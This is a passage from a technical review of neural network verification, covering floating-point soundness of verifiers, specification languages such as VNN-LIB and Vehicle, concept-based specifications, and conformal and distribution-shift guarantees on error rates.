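|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 | 0 | 59 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 100 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 100 | 0 | 27 | 8 |
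| PyRAT | 89 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| CORA | 99 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 65 | 14 | 11 | 0 |

The published totals of wrong results combine false proofs with reported violations that lack a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, made its only main-track error on a benchmark that its own team had proposed. Vibecheck, which its developer wrote by prompting AI models, came second overall without a wrong result.

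Tests can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain. In the long term, the organisers want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Users would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much smaller than the verifier. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing methods of this kind work only with particular verifiers.

### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

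Even a verifier without bugs may prove something about a network that behaves differently from the deployed program. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the result of exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every result that the deployed program can return.

The sum from the start of this section shows the difference. A verifier that rounds outwards and computes (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gets the interval [1, 1]. This contains the exact answer, 1, so the verifier is theoretically sound. But if the deployed program computes (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³, it returns 0, which is outside the interval. A verifier that uses the program's order of operations gets [0, 2], which contains both answers.

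Szász and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the deployed program may add terms in any order, then for some inputs and some order, the verifier's interval will be too narrow. Adding the terms from largest to smallest does not always give the most extreme result, and they suspect that finding the order that does is computationally intractable.

They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on MNIST networks that they had altered to behave differently depending on how the computer did its arithmetic. One network's accuracy on the same graphics processor fell from 98.11% to 0.11% when it received images one at a time instead of ten at a time. All the verifiers detected the problem in that network, but each missed it in at least two others. One of the missed networks failed when it ran at a different precision from the verifier's. Another could in principle fail if numbers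 were added in certain orders, but it worked normally in all eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size tested.

These networks were built to mislead the verifier. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also uses the verified certifier's method to examine normally trained networks. That certifier makes no rounding errors itself, but it assumes that the network makes none either. For three networks running in single precision, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ or less. Murray also searched for ordinary images that contradicted a certificate at the radii normally used for these networks, and found none.

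Murray then altered the weights of the MNIST network so that its rounding errors grew by a factor of about a million. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 test images at an ℓ2 distance of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and at least 370 on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of the certified CIFAR-10 images.

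For developers who train their own networks in single precision, bugs therefore seem a greater danger than rounding in the network. Anyone who downloads a network from a stranger has to consider both.

### Certificates that allow for the network's rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot account for rounding in the network, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead keeps the constant for the exact network and separately bounds the rounding error. Let m be the measured margin between the leading class and a rival, and L a bound on how fast the exact margin can change. The input receives a certificate at ε if, for every rival class,

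m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other point in the ball. The proof needs both because it goes from the rounded margin at x to the exact margin at x, then to the exact margin at x′, and finally to the rounded margin at x′.

Suppose m = 1.4, L = 1.41 and ε = 0.9. Then m − Lε is about 0.13. The input receives a certificate if each rounding bound is 0.05, but not if each is 0.07. The rounding bounds hold for any order of addition, so certification doesn't require knowing which order the hardware uses.

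The table shows the effect on certified accuracy. The last column uses an extra run of the network in double precision to measure the rounding error more closely. Developers can do this run before deployment.

| Dataset | ℓ2 ε | Ignoring the network's rounding | Allowing for it | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
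| EMNIST (handwritten characters, 47 classes) | 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| HIGGS (particle physics measurements) | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are very large relative to ε. The rounding bounds grow with the size of the numbers in the calculation, while Lε does not. A network with the same design lost less than one point on another set of handwritten characters.

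Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate found earlier. Each check takes a few milliseconds, and computing the Lipschitz constants for CIFAR-10 takes about 20 seconds instead of tens of hours. But the certifier handles only simple ReLU networks, and in 16-bit arithmetic its rounding bounds are so large that it certifies nothing. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that applies it. Developers therefore still have to choose between a certifier whose code is verified and one that allows for rounding in the network.

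Murray identifies ERAN as the only public verifier that allows for floating-point rounding in networks of this size. In single precision, ERAN's standard version certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks tested.

Developers can also make the deployed arithmetic more predictable. If the program always adds terms in the same order, a verifier that copies the program's order, precision and rounding produces practically sound bounds. The proof applies only to that setup, so a new processor or library may require a new proof. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256. Addition is then exact in any order as long as the total stays within range, and the rounding error in each multiplication has a known limit. However, developers must convert the network to this format, which may reduce its accuracy,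 and verify the converted version.

### What changes for randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids most of the problems caused by rounding inside the network. Its theorem holds for any base classifier f, so f can be the deployed program, including its rounding. The votes must come from that program, because developers who certify inputs on one machine and deploy on another that rounds differently have certified a different classifier from the one they deployed.

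Rounding still matters in two places. The program that turns the vote count into a radius can round the result up, but outward rounding fixes this with little extra computation because the formula is short. The noise is harder to fix. The theorem assumes exact Gaussian noise, but a computer draws from a finite set of values and rounds again when it adds them to the image. The last digits of the noisy copies may then contain traces of the original image. In principle, f's output could depend on those traces, and the theorem no longer rules this out. The 0.1% failure rate that smoothing allows accounts only for unlucky samples, so it does not cover these rounding errors.

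Fixed-point arithmetic can help here too. If the pixels and the noise are both whole numbers, the computer can add them exactly, but the certificate must then come from a theorem about discrete noise, such as those of Lee and colleagues. Code verification is also useful, because a small programming error can invalidate the statistics. For example, if a program used the same noisy copies to choose the leading class and to estimate that class's probability, it would tend to overestimate both the probability and the radius.

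## Can the requirement be written so that a verifier can check it?

Engineers can often write the requirement in a form a verifier can check when a network's inputs are measured quantities, such as speed and distance. They usually can't for images and text, because nobody has a formula for, say, which images show a pedestrian. Researchers have tried using the outputs of an older algorithm or a second network in place of the formula. A proof then covers the original requirement only as far as those outputs match it.

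### The general form

Most verifiers handle specifications of the form

for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)),

where f is the network, P is a condition on its inputs and Q is a condition on its outputs. Most tools require both conditions to be linear, which means that they compare weighted sums of the inputs or outputs with fixed numbers. For local robustness, P restricts x to the perturbation ball and Q requires the same class.

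The engineers who designed the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance software wrote specifications of this kind from their knowledge of flying. In one, P requires the intruder to be at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at most 60 feet per second, while the aircraft itself flies at least 1,145 feet per second. Q requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500. Instruments measure each input, and an aircraft expert can judge whether the limits are sensible without knowing about neural networks.

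For a pedestrian detector, Q is just as easy to write, since it only requires "pedestrian" to get the highest score. P would need an exact definition of the images that show a pedestrian, and Bollig pointed out that such a definition would probably make the network unnecessary. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the same difficulty in terms of the data manifold, the set of inputs that a network will encounter. In most applications it has no precise mathematical definition, so specifications usually use small regions around the training examples instead, even though these regions cover new images poorly.

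### Can similarity of meaning be specified?

One could avoid defining "pedestrian" by requiring the network to give the same answer for any two images with the same meaning. Mangal and colleagues argue that this doesn't work either, because nobody can specify semantic similarity in general in a form that a certifier can use. They also object to letting a second network judge similarity, because an attacker could fool both networks at once.

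Suppose the judge gives each pair of images a score s between 0 and 1, and the specification requires f(x′) = f(x) whenever s(x, x′) is at least 0.9. This specification is formal because the judge, like the classifier, is a known formula. A verifier could in principle analyse both networks at once. If the proof succeeded, no attacker could find an image that scores at least 0.9 with x but gets a different label from the classifier.

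The problem is that the judge can make mistakes. Faint noise might lower its score to 0.5 even though people see no change. The proof would then not cover the noisy image, and the same noise might also change the classifier's prediction. The judge might also give 0.95 to a three that someone has redrawn as an eight, and the specification would then wrongly require the classifier to label it a three.

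So a proof that relies on a learned judge can be correct and still guarantee nothing about similarity as people see it. Norm balls make both kinds of mistake too, but anyone can calculate whether an image is inside one, and researchers can show people images at a given distance to test whether ε is too large. It is much harder to survey the region that a judge with millions of weights would accept, which could include images unrelated to x. Mangal and colleagues therefore have a strong case about similarity in general, but it doesn't rule out narrower kinds, such as rotation by a limited angle, which they accept can be specified.

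Neither formal verification nor randomized smoothing can currently make much use of a learned judge. A verifier would have to analyse two large networks together, the model and the judge, and the theorems behind randomized smoothing don't cover regions as irregular as those a judge would define.

### One property in four languages

Translating a requirement for a verifier can introduce errors, even when the requirement is about measured quantities. For example, a small network that tells a car whether to brake might take the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed, and return scores for "brake" and "continue". The software divides the distance by 200 and the speed by 50 before passing them to the network. The requirement is that "brake" gets the higher score whenever the obstacle is at most 10 metres away and the speed is between 20 and 50 metres per second.

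VNN-LIB is the query language of the yearly verification competition. In its original version, the core of the query is:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 0.05))
(assert (>= X_1 0.4))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
```

The last line states the opposite of the requirement, because VNN-LIB can only express the question of whether some input satisfies all the lines. If no input does, the property holds. The engineer has to reverse the condition and convert the units by hand, and a mistake in either step can produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

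The format also needs a lower and an upper bound for every input value. Local robustness at one 28 × 28 digit therefore takes 1,568 bounds. Cordeiro and colleagues say the full file for a similar example is a couple of thousand lines long, although the property can be written in one line of mathematics. A 224 × 224 colour image would need 301,056 bounds.

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, list further defects. The original version describes only one network, with one input and one output. It has no formal syntax, so different tools accept incompatible variants. It also has no formal semantics, meaning that nothing defines exactly which mathematical question a query asks, and no way to state whether the verifier should use real or rounded numbers. In the new version, the braking query begins by declaring the network:

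```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.05))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

The other three bounds follow the same pattern. An engineer who writes "real" lets the verifier ignore rounding and accepts that the result may not hold for the deployed program. Writing "float32" instead makes the requirement apply to single-precision arithmetic.

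Version 2.0 can also express requirements that compare several runs of a network. One such requirement is that a higher speed must never lower the score for "brake". Checking it takes two inputs with the same distance and different speeds, so the query declares a second network and marks it as equal to the first. Previously, users had to merge both copies into one file. The merged file was no longer the one they deployed, and verifiers could not reuse bounds from one copy for the other. Version 2.0 can also constrain neurons inside a network, as the activation patterns described earlier require.

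It still has no quantifiers within conditions and no way to refer to a whole image at once, so the digit needs the same 1,568 bounds. Queries refer to network files in ONNX, a format with no formal semantics of its own. Roy and colleagues therefore state what a definition of ONNX would have to supply and define the meaning of a query relative to that.

CAISAR and Vehicle are higher-level languages that generate the queries automatically. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, build on an existing language for verifying ordinary software. The braking property looks roughly like this:

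```
forall x. has_length x 2 ->
  0.0 .<= x[0] .<= 10.0 -> 20.0 .<= x[1] .<= 50.0 ->
  let y = controller @@ (scale x) in y[0] .> y[1]
```

In Vehicle, the tool of Daggitt and colleagues, it becomes:

```
forall x . 0 <= x ! distance <= 10 and 20 <= x ! speed <= 50 =>
  controller (scale x) ! brake > controller (scale x) ! continue
```

Both versions use metres and metres per second, and both state the requirement itself instead of its opposite. The engineer defines "scale" once in the same file, and the tool does the conversion.

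| | VNN-LIB 1.0 | VNN-LIB 2.0 | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several networks in one property | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Physical units, with the conversion included | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can load a dataset | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can generate a training objective | No | No | No | Yes |

CAISAR can send its queries to nine verification tools, while Vehicle uses only Marabou. Neither can handle alternating quantifiers, as in "for every distance there is a speed at which the car doesn't brake". Vehicle also rejects non-linear conditions, because Marabou can't check them, and shows the user which part of the specification caused the problem. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle is hard to apply to vision and language, which lack clear criteria for correctness.

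### Properties that tools can state but not prove

CAISAR moves parts of the specification into the network. For the braking property, it would add operations that divide the inputs by 200 and 50, producing a larger network that accepts metres. If a property involves two networks, CAISAR joins them into one. Existing verifiers do not need to be modified to check the result, but the extra operations slow them down.

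Alberti and colleagues tested verifiers on ten ACAS Xu properties, written first in the network's own numbers and then in physical units. PyRAT settled six of the ten in the first form but two in the second, and ran out of time on the rest. Another verifier, nnenum, settled all ten in the first form but seven in the second, because it crashed on three. Marabou's Python interface reported violations of three properties that the networks satisfy. When the researchers asked whether two networks' outputs always differ by at most 0.125, every verifier ran out of time.

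These languages help with networks that a verifier checks, but they can't describe a smoothed classifier directly, because its output is a vote over all possible noise values rather than the result of a fixed series of operations. Writing P and Q can still be useful for smoothing when there are few inputs. In the braking example, P covers a rectangle measuring 0.05 by 0.6 in the network's input units. Seven overlapping ℓ2 balls of radius 0.05 cover it, so seven smoothing certificates for "brake" would establish the property. If each certificate has a 0.1% failure probability, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 0.7%. The number of balls needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

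### Specifications from older algorithms

In some applications, a network replaces an algorithm that engineers have trusted for years. In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) use the older algorithms to write the specification. They tested their method, SpecTRA, on Pensieve, a network that chooses one of six picture qualities for each piece of a streamed video. Higher quality looks better but takes longer to download, and the video stops if the buffer of downloaded pieces runs out.

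SpecTRA builds its specifications from records of what two older algorithms did.

1. Divide the input space into small boxes, based on how many seconds of video are in the buffer and how long recent downloads took.
2. Keep the boxes that contain enough records from both algorithms and in which at least one of the six qualities never occurs.
3. Group neighbouring boxes that allow similar choices.
4. Draw the smallest box around each group. This box becomes P, and Q allows every choice that either algorithm made in the group.

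One of the 30 resulting specifications applies when the buffer holds four to five seconds of video and the last three downloads were slow, taking at least 2.8, 2.8 and 5.4 seconds. It allows only the two lowest qualities, 300 and 750 kilobits per second. This makes sense because a larger download might stop the video.

Chaudhary and colleagues then ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on each of three versions of Pensieve, with a limit of ten minutes per specification. The table also shows how the networks behaved on recorded test inputs.

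| Pensieve version | Test inputs covered by a specification | Covered inputs where the network complied | Specifications proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 13% | 99% | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Medium | 26% | 97% | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Large | 21% | 98% | 1 | 28 | 1 |

The large network violated 28 of the 30 specifications for at least one input, but it complied on 98% of the test inputs they covered. The verifier searches the whole box for a single violation, and it lets any variable that the specification doesn't mention take any value in its observed range. Some violations may therefore involve combinations that never occur in practice. Others look like real faults. In one, the buffer held only one piece of video and the previous download had been slow, but the large network chose the highest quality, 4,300 kilobits per second, when one of the older algorithms would have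 chosen 300.

A network can violate a specification without being wrong. SpecTRA derived the specifications partly from the behaviour of the two older algorithms, yet one of those algorithms broke them on 13% of the test inputs they covered. Developers also adopt a network to outperform the algorithms it replaces. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore describe the specifications as guidance, not strict requirements.

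The method was less informative for Aurora, a network that adjusts how fast a computer sends data. SpecTRA produced one specification, which requires the sending rate to change but accepts almost any increase or decrease. Even so, the verifier ran out of time on all three versions of the network.

SpecTRA's specifications are in a form verifiers can check, because each P is a box of inputs and each Q is a list of allowed outputs. Developers of a smoothed classifier could use the specifications as tests, or certify part of a box by showing that the classifier predicts one allowed class throughout a ball inside it.

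### Specifications from human concepts

Older algorithms don't help with recognising trucks, but people can say what they expect a truck to have. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) let engineers write rules such as "if the network predicts truck, then wheels are more strongly present in the image than ears". They measure the strength of each concept with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images. One network turns an image into a vector of 512 numbers, and the other does the same for text. An image's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of a caption that fits it.

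The classifier they checked was a ResNet18 with 96.73% accuracy on ten classes. It turns each image into a vector of 512 numbers, which its last layer uses to choose a class. They fitted a linear formula that converts these vectors into CLIP's. To measure "wheels" in an image, they convert the classifier's vector and compare its direction with those of CLIP's vectors for captions about wheels.

The verifier then only has to analyse the last layer. For each class, the researchers recorded the smallest and largest value of each of the 512 numbers over images that the classifier assigned to that class. These ranges form a box, and the verifier searches it for a point that the last layer labels "truck" but where "ears" is stronger than "wheels". Each search takes at most a few seconds because the last layer and the conversion are linear. The researchers limited the search to the box because most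 arrays of pixels show nothing meaningful, and finding violations among them would be useless.

The researchers acknowledge that the proof is sound only relative to how CLIP represents wheels and ears and to the fitted conversion. In one of their test images, the classifier mistook a plane for a ship. CLIP recognised the plane when it processed the image directly, but it classified the plane as a ship when given the classifier's converted numbers. CLIP, acting as the judge, repeated the mistake because it depended on the classifier's representation of the image. This is the danger described in the 2023 argument about learned judges, though here it arose without an attacker.

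The box is an approximation too. It contains combinations of numbers that no image produces, and it may leave out combinations that a new or attacked image does produce. The rule about wheels and ears tests whether the classifier has sensible reasons for answering "truck", not whether it recognises every truck. The language allows rules in the other direction, such as requiring "truck" or "car" for anything metallic with wheels and no ears, but these depend just as much on CLIP.

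Concept-based specifications help with networks whose last layers a verifier can analyse. They don't extend to a smoothed classifier, because it takes a vote over predictions on many noisy copies of the input, and each copy has its own 512 numbers.

### Training towards the property

A network trained only on examples will often fail a specification, so developers may also train it to satisfy one. Vehicle does this by turning the specification into a penalty for how badly the network violates it. For example, if "brake" must score higher than "continue" but the scores are 1.2 and 1.5, the penalty might be 0.3. The penalty is zero when "brake" scores higher. Training repeatedly picks inputs the specification covers, often by searching for the worst ones, and adjusts the weights to reduce both this penalty and the ordinary training error. Since training tries only some inputs, a verifier still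 has to check the trained network.

The property used in training may differ from the one the verifier checks. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, found that common training methods correspond to different definitions of robustness. Adding altered copies of images to the training data is meant to make the network give the correct class the highest score throughout the ball. Adversarial training, which uses the most harmful altered images it can find, is meant to limit how much the scores change. Lipschitz training limits the change in scores in proportion to the change in the input.

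Four small networks were trained on images of clothing, and Marabou was used to check 200 test images for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to ε = 0.1. Each column of the table gives the property used in training, and each row gives the property Marabou tried to prove.

| Verified property | Ordinary training | True class above 52% | Scores move by at most 10 | Scores move at most 10 times as far as the input |
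|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right class throughout the ball | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Scores move by at most 10 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Scores move at most 10 times as far as the input | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training to keep each score from moving by more than 10 succeeded for 65.8% of images, but only 2.0% had a proof that the class stayed correct. If every score can move by 10, the correct class can lose a lead of up to 20. Lipschitz training did better partly because its target was stricter, allowing the scores to move by only 1 within a ball of radius 0.1. None of the networks provably met the Lipschitz condition itself, which Casadio and colleagues consider too hard for current verifiers.

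They recommend training for a stronger property than the one to be verified, and advise against definitions of robustness based on the predicted class. If an image is a borderline case between a seven and a nine, a small change in the scores from 51% to 49% may be quite reasonable, but it violates any requirement that the class stay the same. But whether the class can change still matters for an application that acts on it, and a limit on how much the scores can change rules out a change of class only when the top score's lead is large enough.

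Vehicle removes one source of mismatch by generating the training penalty and the verification query from the same specification. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the two are logically equivalent, though training may still fail to achieve the property. Even a network that has the property may fail an incomplete verifier's check, so *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) recommends training with the verifier's own bounds, as interval bound propagation does. Cordeiro and colleagues note that such methods currently accept only a limited range of specifications.

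Smoothed classifiers need a different training target, because their certificates depend on how the base classifier labels noisy copies of an input. Casadio and colleagues found that adding randomly altered images to the training data made their small networks easier to attack than ordinary training did. But training on random noise helps smoothed classifiers. Developers must therefore choose the kind of proof they want before they train the network.

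## Can a guarantee about error rates fill the gap?

A guarantee about error rates can fill part of the gap. Nobody has a formula for which images show a pedestrian, but people can label a sample of images, and statistical methods can turn the sample into a limit on how often a system is wrong. This limit applies to the average over future inputs, so it doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. It also holds only while new inputs resemble the sample.

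### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single label. The developer chooses a target, such as a 10% error rate, and the method makes the sets large enough that on average at least 90% of them contain the true label. This share is called coverage. The method works with any trained model and needs only some labelled examples, called calibration examples, that were not used to train the model.

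1. Score each calibration example by how badly its true label fits the model's output. A simple score is one minus the probability that the model gives to the true label.
2. Sort the scores and choose a threshold. For n examples and a target error rate α, *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) gives the threshold as the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 examples and α = 0.1, this is the 900th smallest.
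3. For a new input, score every possible label and output all labels with scores at or below the threshold.

Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.85. The set then contains every label that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives 0.6 to "cat", 0.3 to "dog" and 0.1 to "fox", the output is "cat or dog".

The guarantee is that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α. It assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case it is no higher than the threshold.

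The proof doesn't require the model to be accurate, but a bad model produces large sets. A classifier that answers "cat" to every input with full confidence is useless, yet it would receive a certificate at any radius. If a tenth of the calibration examples are cats, the true labels of the rest all score 1. The 900th smallest score is then 1, so every conformal set contains all the labels, and the size of the sets shows that the classifier is useless.

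The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. For a given set of 999 examples, the actual coverage will usually be within two percentage points of 90%. With 99 examples, it may be six points away.

Sets of different sizes can have very different error rates. Suppose that half of a system's sets contain one label and the other half contain every label. The sets with every label are never wrong, so all the errors are in the single-label sets. If overall coverage is 90%, then 20% of the single-label sets are wrong. An application that acts only on single-label sets would need to measure their error rate separately.

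### Adjusting the threshold for attacks

An attacker who alters the new input breaks exchangeability, because the calibration examples are unaltered. Robust conformal prediction restores the guarantee with certified bounds on how much a label's score can change when the input moves by at most r. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) describes two ways to use these bounds.

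- When an input arrives, the system can give each label the lowest score it could have anywhere within r. The original input lies within r, so the new set includes every label that the original's set would have contained.
- Before choosing the threshold, the developer can raise each calibration score to the highest value it could reach within r.

If a Lipschitz bound shows that no score can change by more than 0.1 within r, both methods effectively raise the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95. In the earlier example, "fox" has a score of 0.9, so it joins the set.

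Randomized smoothing can supply the bounds too, but earlier methods needed many noisy copies of each input. In *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) use only one. They add Gaussian noise once to each calibration example and once to each new input. If the set contains the true label with probability β when nobody attacks, an attack of length r in the ℓ2 norm can reduce this probability to no less than

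Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).

The developer therefore aims for higher coverage during calibration. For 90% coverage under attack with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the calibration target is Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.5) ≈ Φ(1.78) ≈ 0.963. With 999 calibration examples, the threshold becomes the 963rd smallest score instead of the 900th. At r = 1, the threshold would be the 1,000th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the system has to output every label.

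The table gives the average number of labels per set for a target of 90%.

| ℓ2 radius r | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | ImageNet sets with at most one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.7 | 14 | 13.9% |
| 0.25 | 3.7 | 34 | 8.2% |
| 0.50 | 5.3 | 98 | 3.6% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 275 | 1.2% |

Sets averaging 34 labels are little help to a system that has to act on one label. A better model gives smaller sets, and using a single noisy copy makes large models practical. With a large image model, Zargarbashi and colleagues needed under three minutes for 5,000 ImageNet images, while an earlier method with similar set sizes would have needed almost six hours. However, the same image can receive a different set each time, because the set depends on the noise. The noise must also be fresh for every input, since an attacker who knows it in advance can break the guarantee.

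Robust conformal prediction still assumes that the attack leaves the true label unchanged. It guarantees that the set for the altered input contains the label of the original. If an attacker redraws a three as an eight, the set has to contain "three" but may omit "eight". If attacks within r can change the true label of 20% of inputs, the 90% guarantee ensures only that at least 70% of the sets contain the label a person would give the altered input.

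### Proxy certificates

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, the same three researchers later applied a similar idea to certificates. They replaced most of the work of randomized smoothing with a quick check, called a proxy, that is allowed to be wrong at a limited rate. The proxy runs the classifier on one noisy copy of the input and approves the prediction if the predicted class's score exceeds a threshold λ. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves a prediction that an attacker has changed.

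To choose λ, the developer collects a few hundred typical images and runs the full smoothing certificate on each. The prediction can't change for images the certificate accepts, so only images it rejects can lead to false approvals. The developer then picks the lowest λ at which the proxy approves few enough of the rejected images. For a limit of 5% with σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, the formula for attacks lowers the limit used in calibration to about 2.7%. With 500 images, the proxy may approve at most 12 that the full certificate rejected.

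On ImageNet at this radius, the results were as follows.

| | Full smoothing certificate | Proxy alone | Proxy, then full certificate if it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images approved | 70.1% | 56.1% | 72.4% |
| Runs of the network per image | 2,000 | 51 | 829 |

The proxy uses 50 of its 51 runs to determine the predicted label and only one to check it. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.29%. The proxy does worse at larger radii. At r = 0.5, it approved 29% of images, compared with 55% for the full certificate, and at r = 0.75, no threshold met the limit.

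The 5% limit applies to changed predictions, not wrong ones. The calibration images have no labels, so the method cannot detect misclassifications among them. On ImageNet, the proxy approved 56.1% of images, but only 48.5% were both approved and correctly classified. About 13.5% of the approved images were therefore misclassified, even without an attack.

The limit also applies to false approvals as a share of all inputs, so the rate among approved answers can be higher. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.12, false approvals made up 2.8% of all images but 6% of approved ones. Among approved images of cats and deer, the rate was about 12%.

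The paper recommends the proxy where occasional false approvals are acceptable, such as when checking large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. A developer who needs a limit on wrong answers would have to add labelled data.

### Accuracy after the inputs change

Suppose a classifier is 80% accurate on its test set, and the images it receives in use are slightly different. In *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) bound how far its accuracy can fall. They measure the change between the old and new distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. The classifier adds random noise to each input before labelling it. If the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, then

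new accuracy ≥ old accuracy − ψ(ε).

The function ψ bounds the difference between the noise around two points a given distance apart. For Gaussian noise and ℓ2 distance, ψ(ε) = 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1. With σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, this is 2Φ(0.25) − 1 ≈ 0.197, so an accuracy of 80% cannot fall below about 60.3%.

An ordinary certificate applies the same perturbation limit to every input, but this bound limits only the average perturbation. An attacker could leave half the inputs unchanged and move the other half by 0.5, for an average of 0.25. The loss would then be at most 38.3 points on the moved half and 19.1 points overall, which is within the bound.

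The method also covers some natural changes that alter pixel values a lot. For shifts in colour balance, the system adds noise to the strength of each colour channel instead of to the pixels. Kumar and colleagues measure these strengths on a scale where an increase of 1 doubles the channel. With σ = 0.5 on this scale, an average shift that makes red about 19% stronger has a size of 0.25, so it again lowers accuracy by at most 19.7 percentage points.

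The bound covers only changes that keep each input's true label. Because it treats two inputs with different labels as infinitely far apart, it also excludes any change in how common each class is. If a wildlife camera moves to a site with more foxes and fewer deer, the distance is infinite and the bound is useless. A test set collected before the change can supply the old accuracy, but the developer must also estimate ε, which measures how far the new inputs have moved.

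*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar formula for networks with a Lipschitz bound, stating that the average loss can rise by at most the size of the shift times a constant that bounds how fast the loss changes with the input. The paper assumes the true label of any given input stays the same while the mix of inputs changes, but this isn't enough for the formula to hold. Suppose the true label is positive above 0 and negative below, almost all inputs lie just above 0, and the classifier always answers "positive". Its output never changes, so the constant is 0 and the formula allows no rise in errors. But if the inputs drift to just below 0, every answer is wrong. The proof compares the losses at two points as if both had the same true label, so the result needs truth proximity as an extra assumption.

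### Weighting by use

Another approach estimates the failure rate in use from how often each kind of input occurs, which software engineers call an operational profile. The developer divides the inputs into kinds, estimates the share pᵢ of each in use and the error rate uᵢ within it, and adds up the products pᵢuᵢ.

Suppose a road-sign classifier is wrong on 0.1% of images in clear weather, 2% in rain and 30% in snow. If these conditions make up 90%, 9% and 1% of its use, the expected error rate is 0.09% + 0.18% + 0.3% = 0.57%. In a winter with 10% snow and 81% clear weather, the same classifier's expected error rate rises to about 3.3%.

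Certificates can supply some of the error rates. The error rate in a cell of the input space is zero if a certified ball covers the whole cell, the true label is constant there, and the prediction is correct at one point in the cell. Dividing the input space into cells this small is practical when the inputs are a few measured quantities. With photographs, almost every new image falls outside the balls around earlier ones, so developers must estimate the error rate from samples. The estimate is only as good as the samples and the assumed frequencies.

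### Sets of states for a controller

The shield that Scarbro and colleagues built for taxiing aeroplanes allows only actions that are acceptable for every state in a conformal set. If the set includes states at both edges of the taxiway, the only acceptable action may be a right turn at one edge and a left turn at the other. The shield then allows no action.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the design with a small simulated robot instead of an aeroplane. They collected 5,500 camera images, used 15% of them for calibration, and divided the safe positions and headings into 15 states. They calculated the chances of failing and of getting stuck over up to 30 steps, for coverage targets of 95%, 99% and 99.5%.

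Higher coverage targets made failures less likely but produced larger sets, so the robot got stuck more often. With a 95% target, it completed more runs than with a shield that uses a single estimate, but with higher targets it completed fewer. Part of the drop in failures at those higher targets came from runs that had stopped early.

These estimates fall short of a guarantee because the calibration images are not exchangeable with the images the robot sees when the shield is running. The calibration images show the robot at random places on the taxiway, but a shielded robot visits some places more than others. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield running, recalibrating and repeating, but they leave it to future work to show that this leads to a guarantee.

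The chance of an error can also grow over a run. Even if each set has 99% coverage, the chance that at least one of 30 sets misses the true state can be as high as 30%. Perception contracts used in system-level proofs instead require a limit that the error never exceeds.

### Subgroups, old data and chosen inputs

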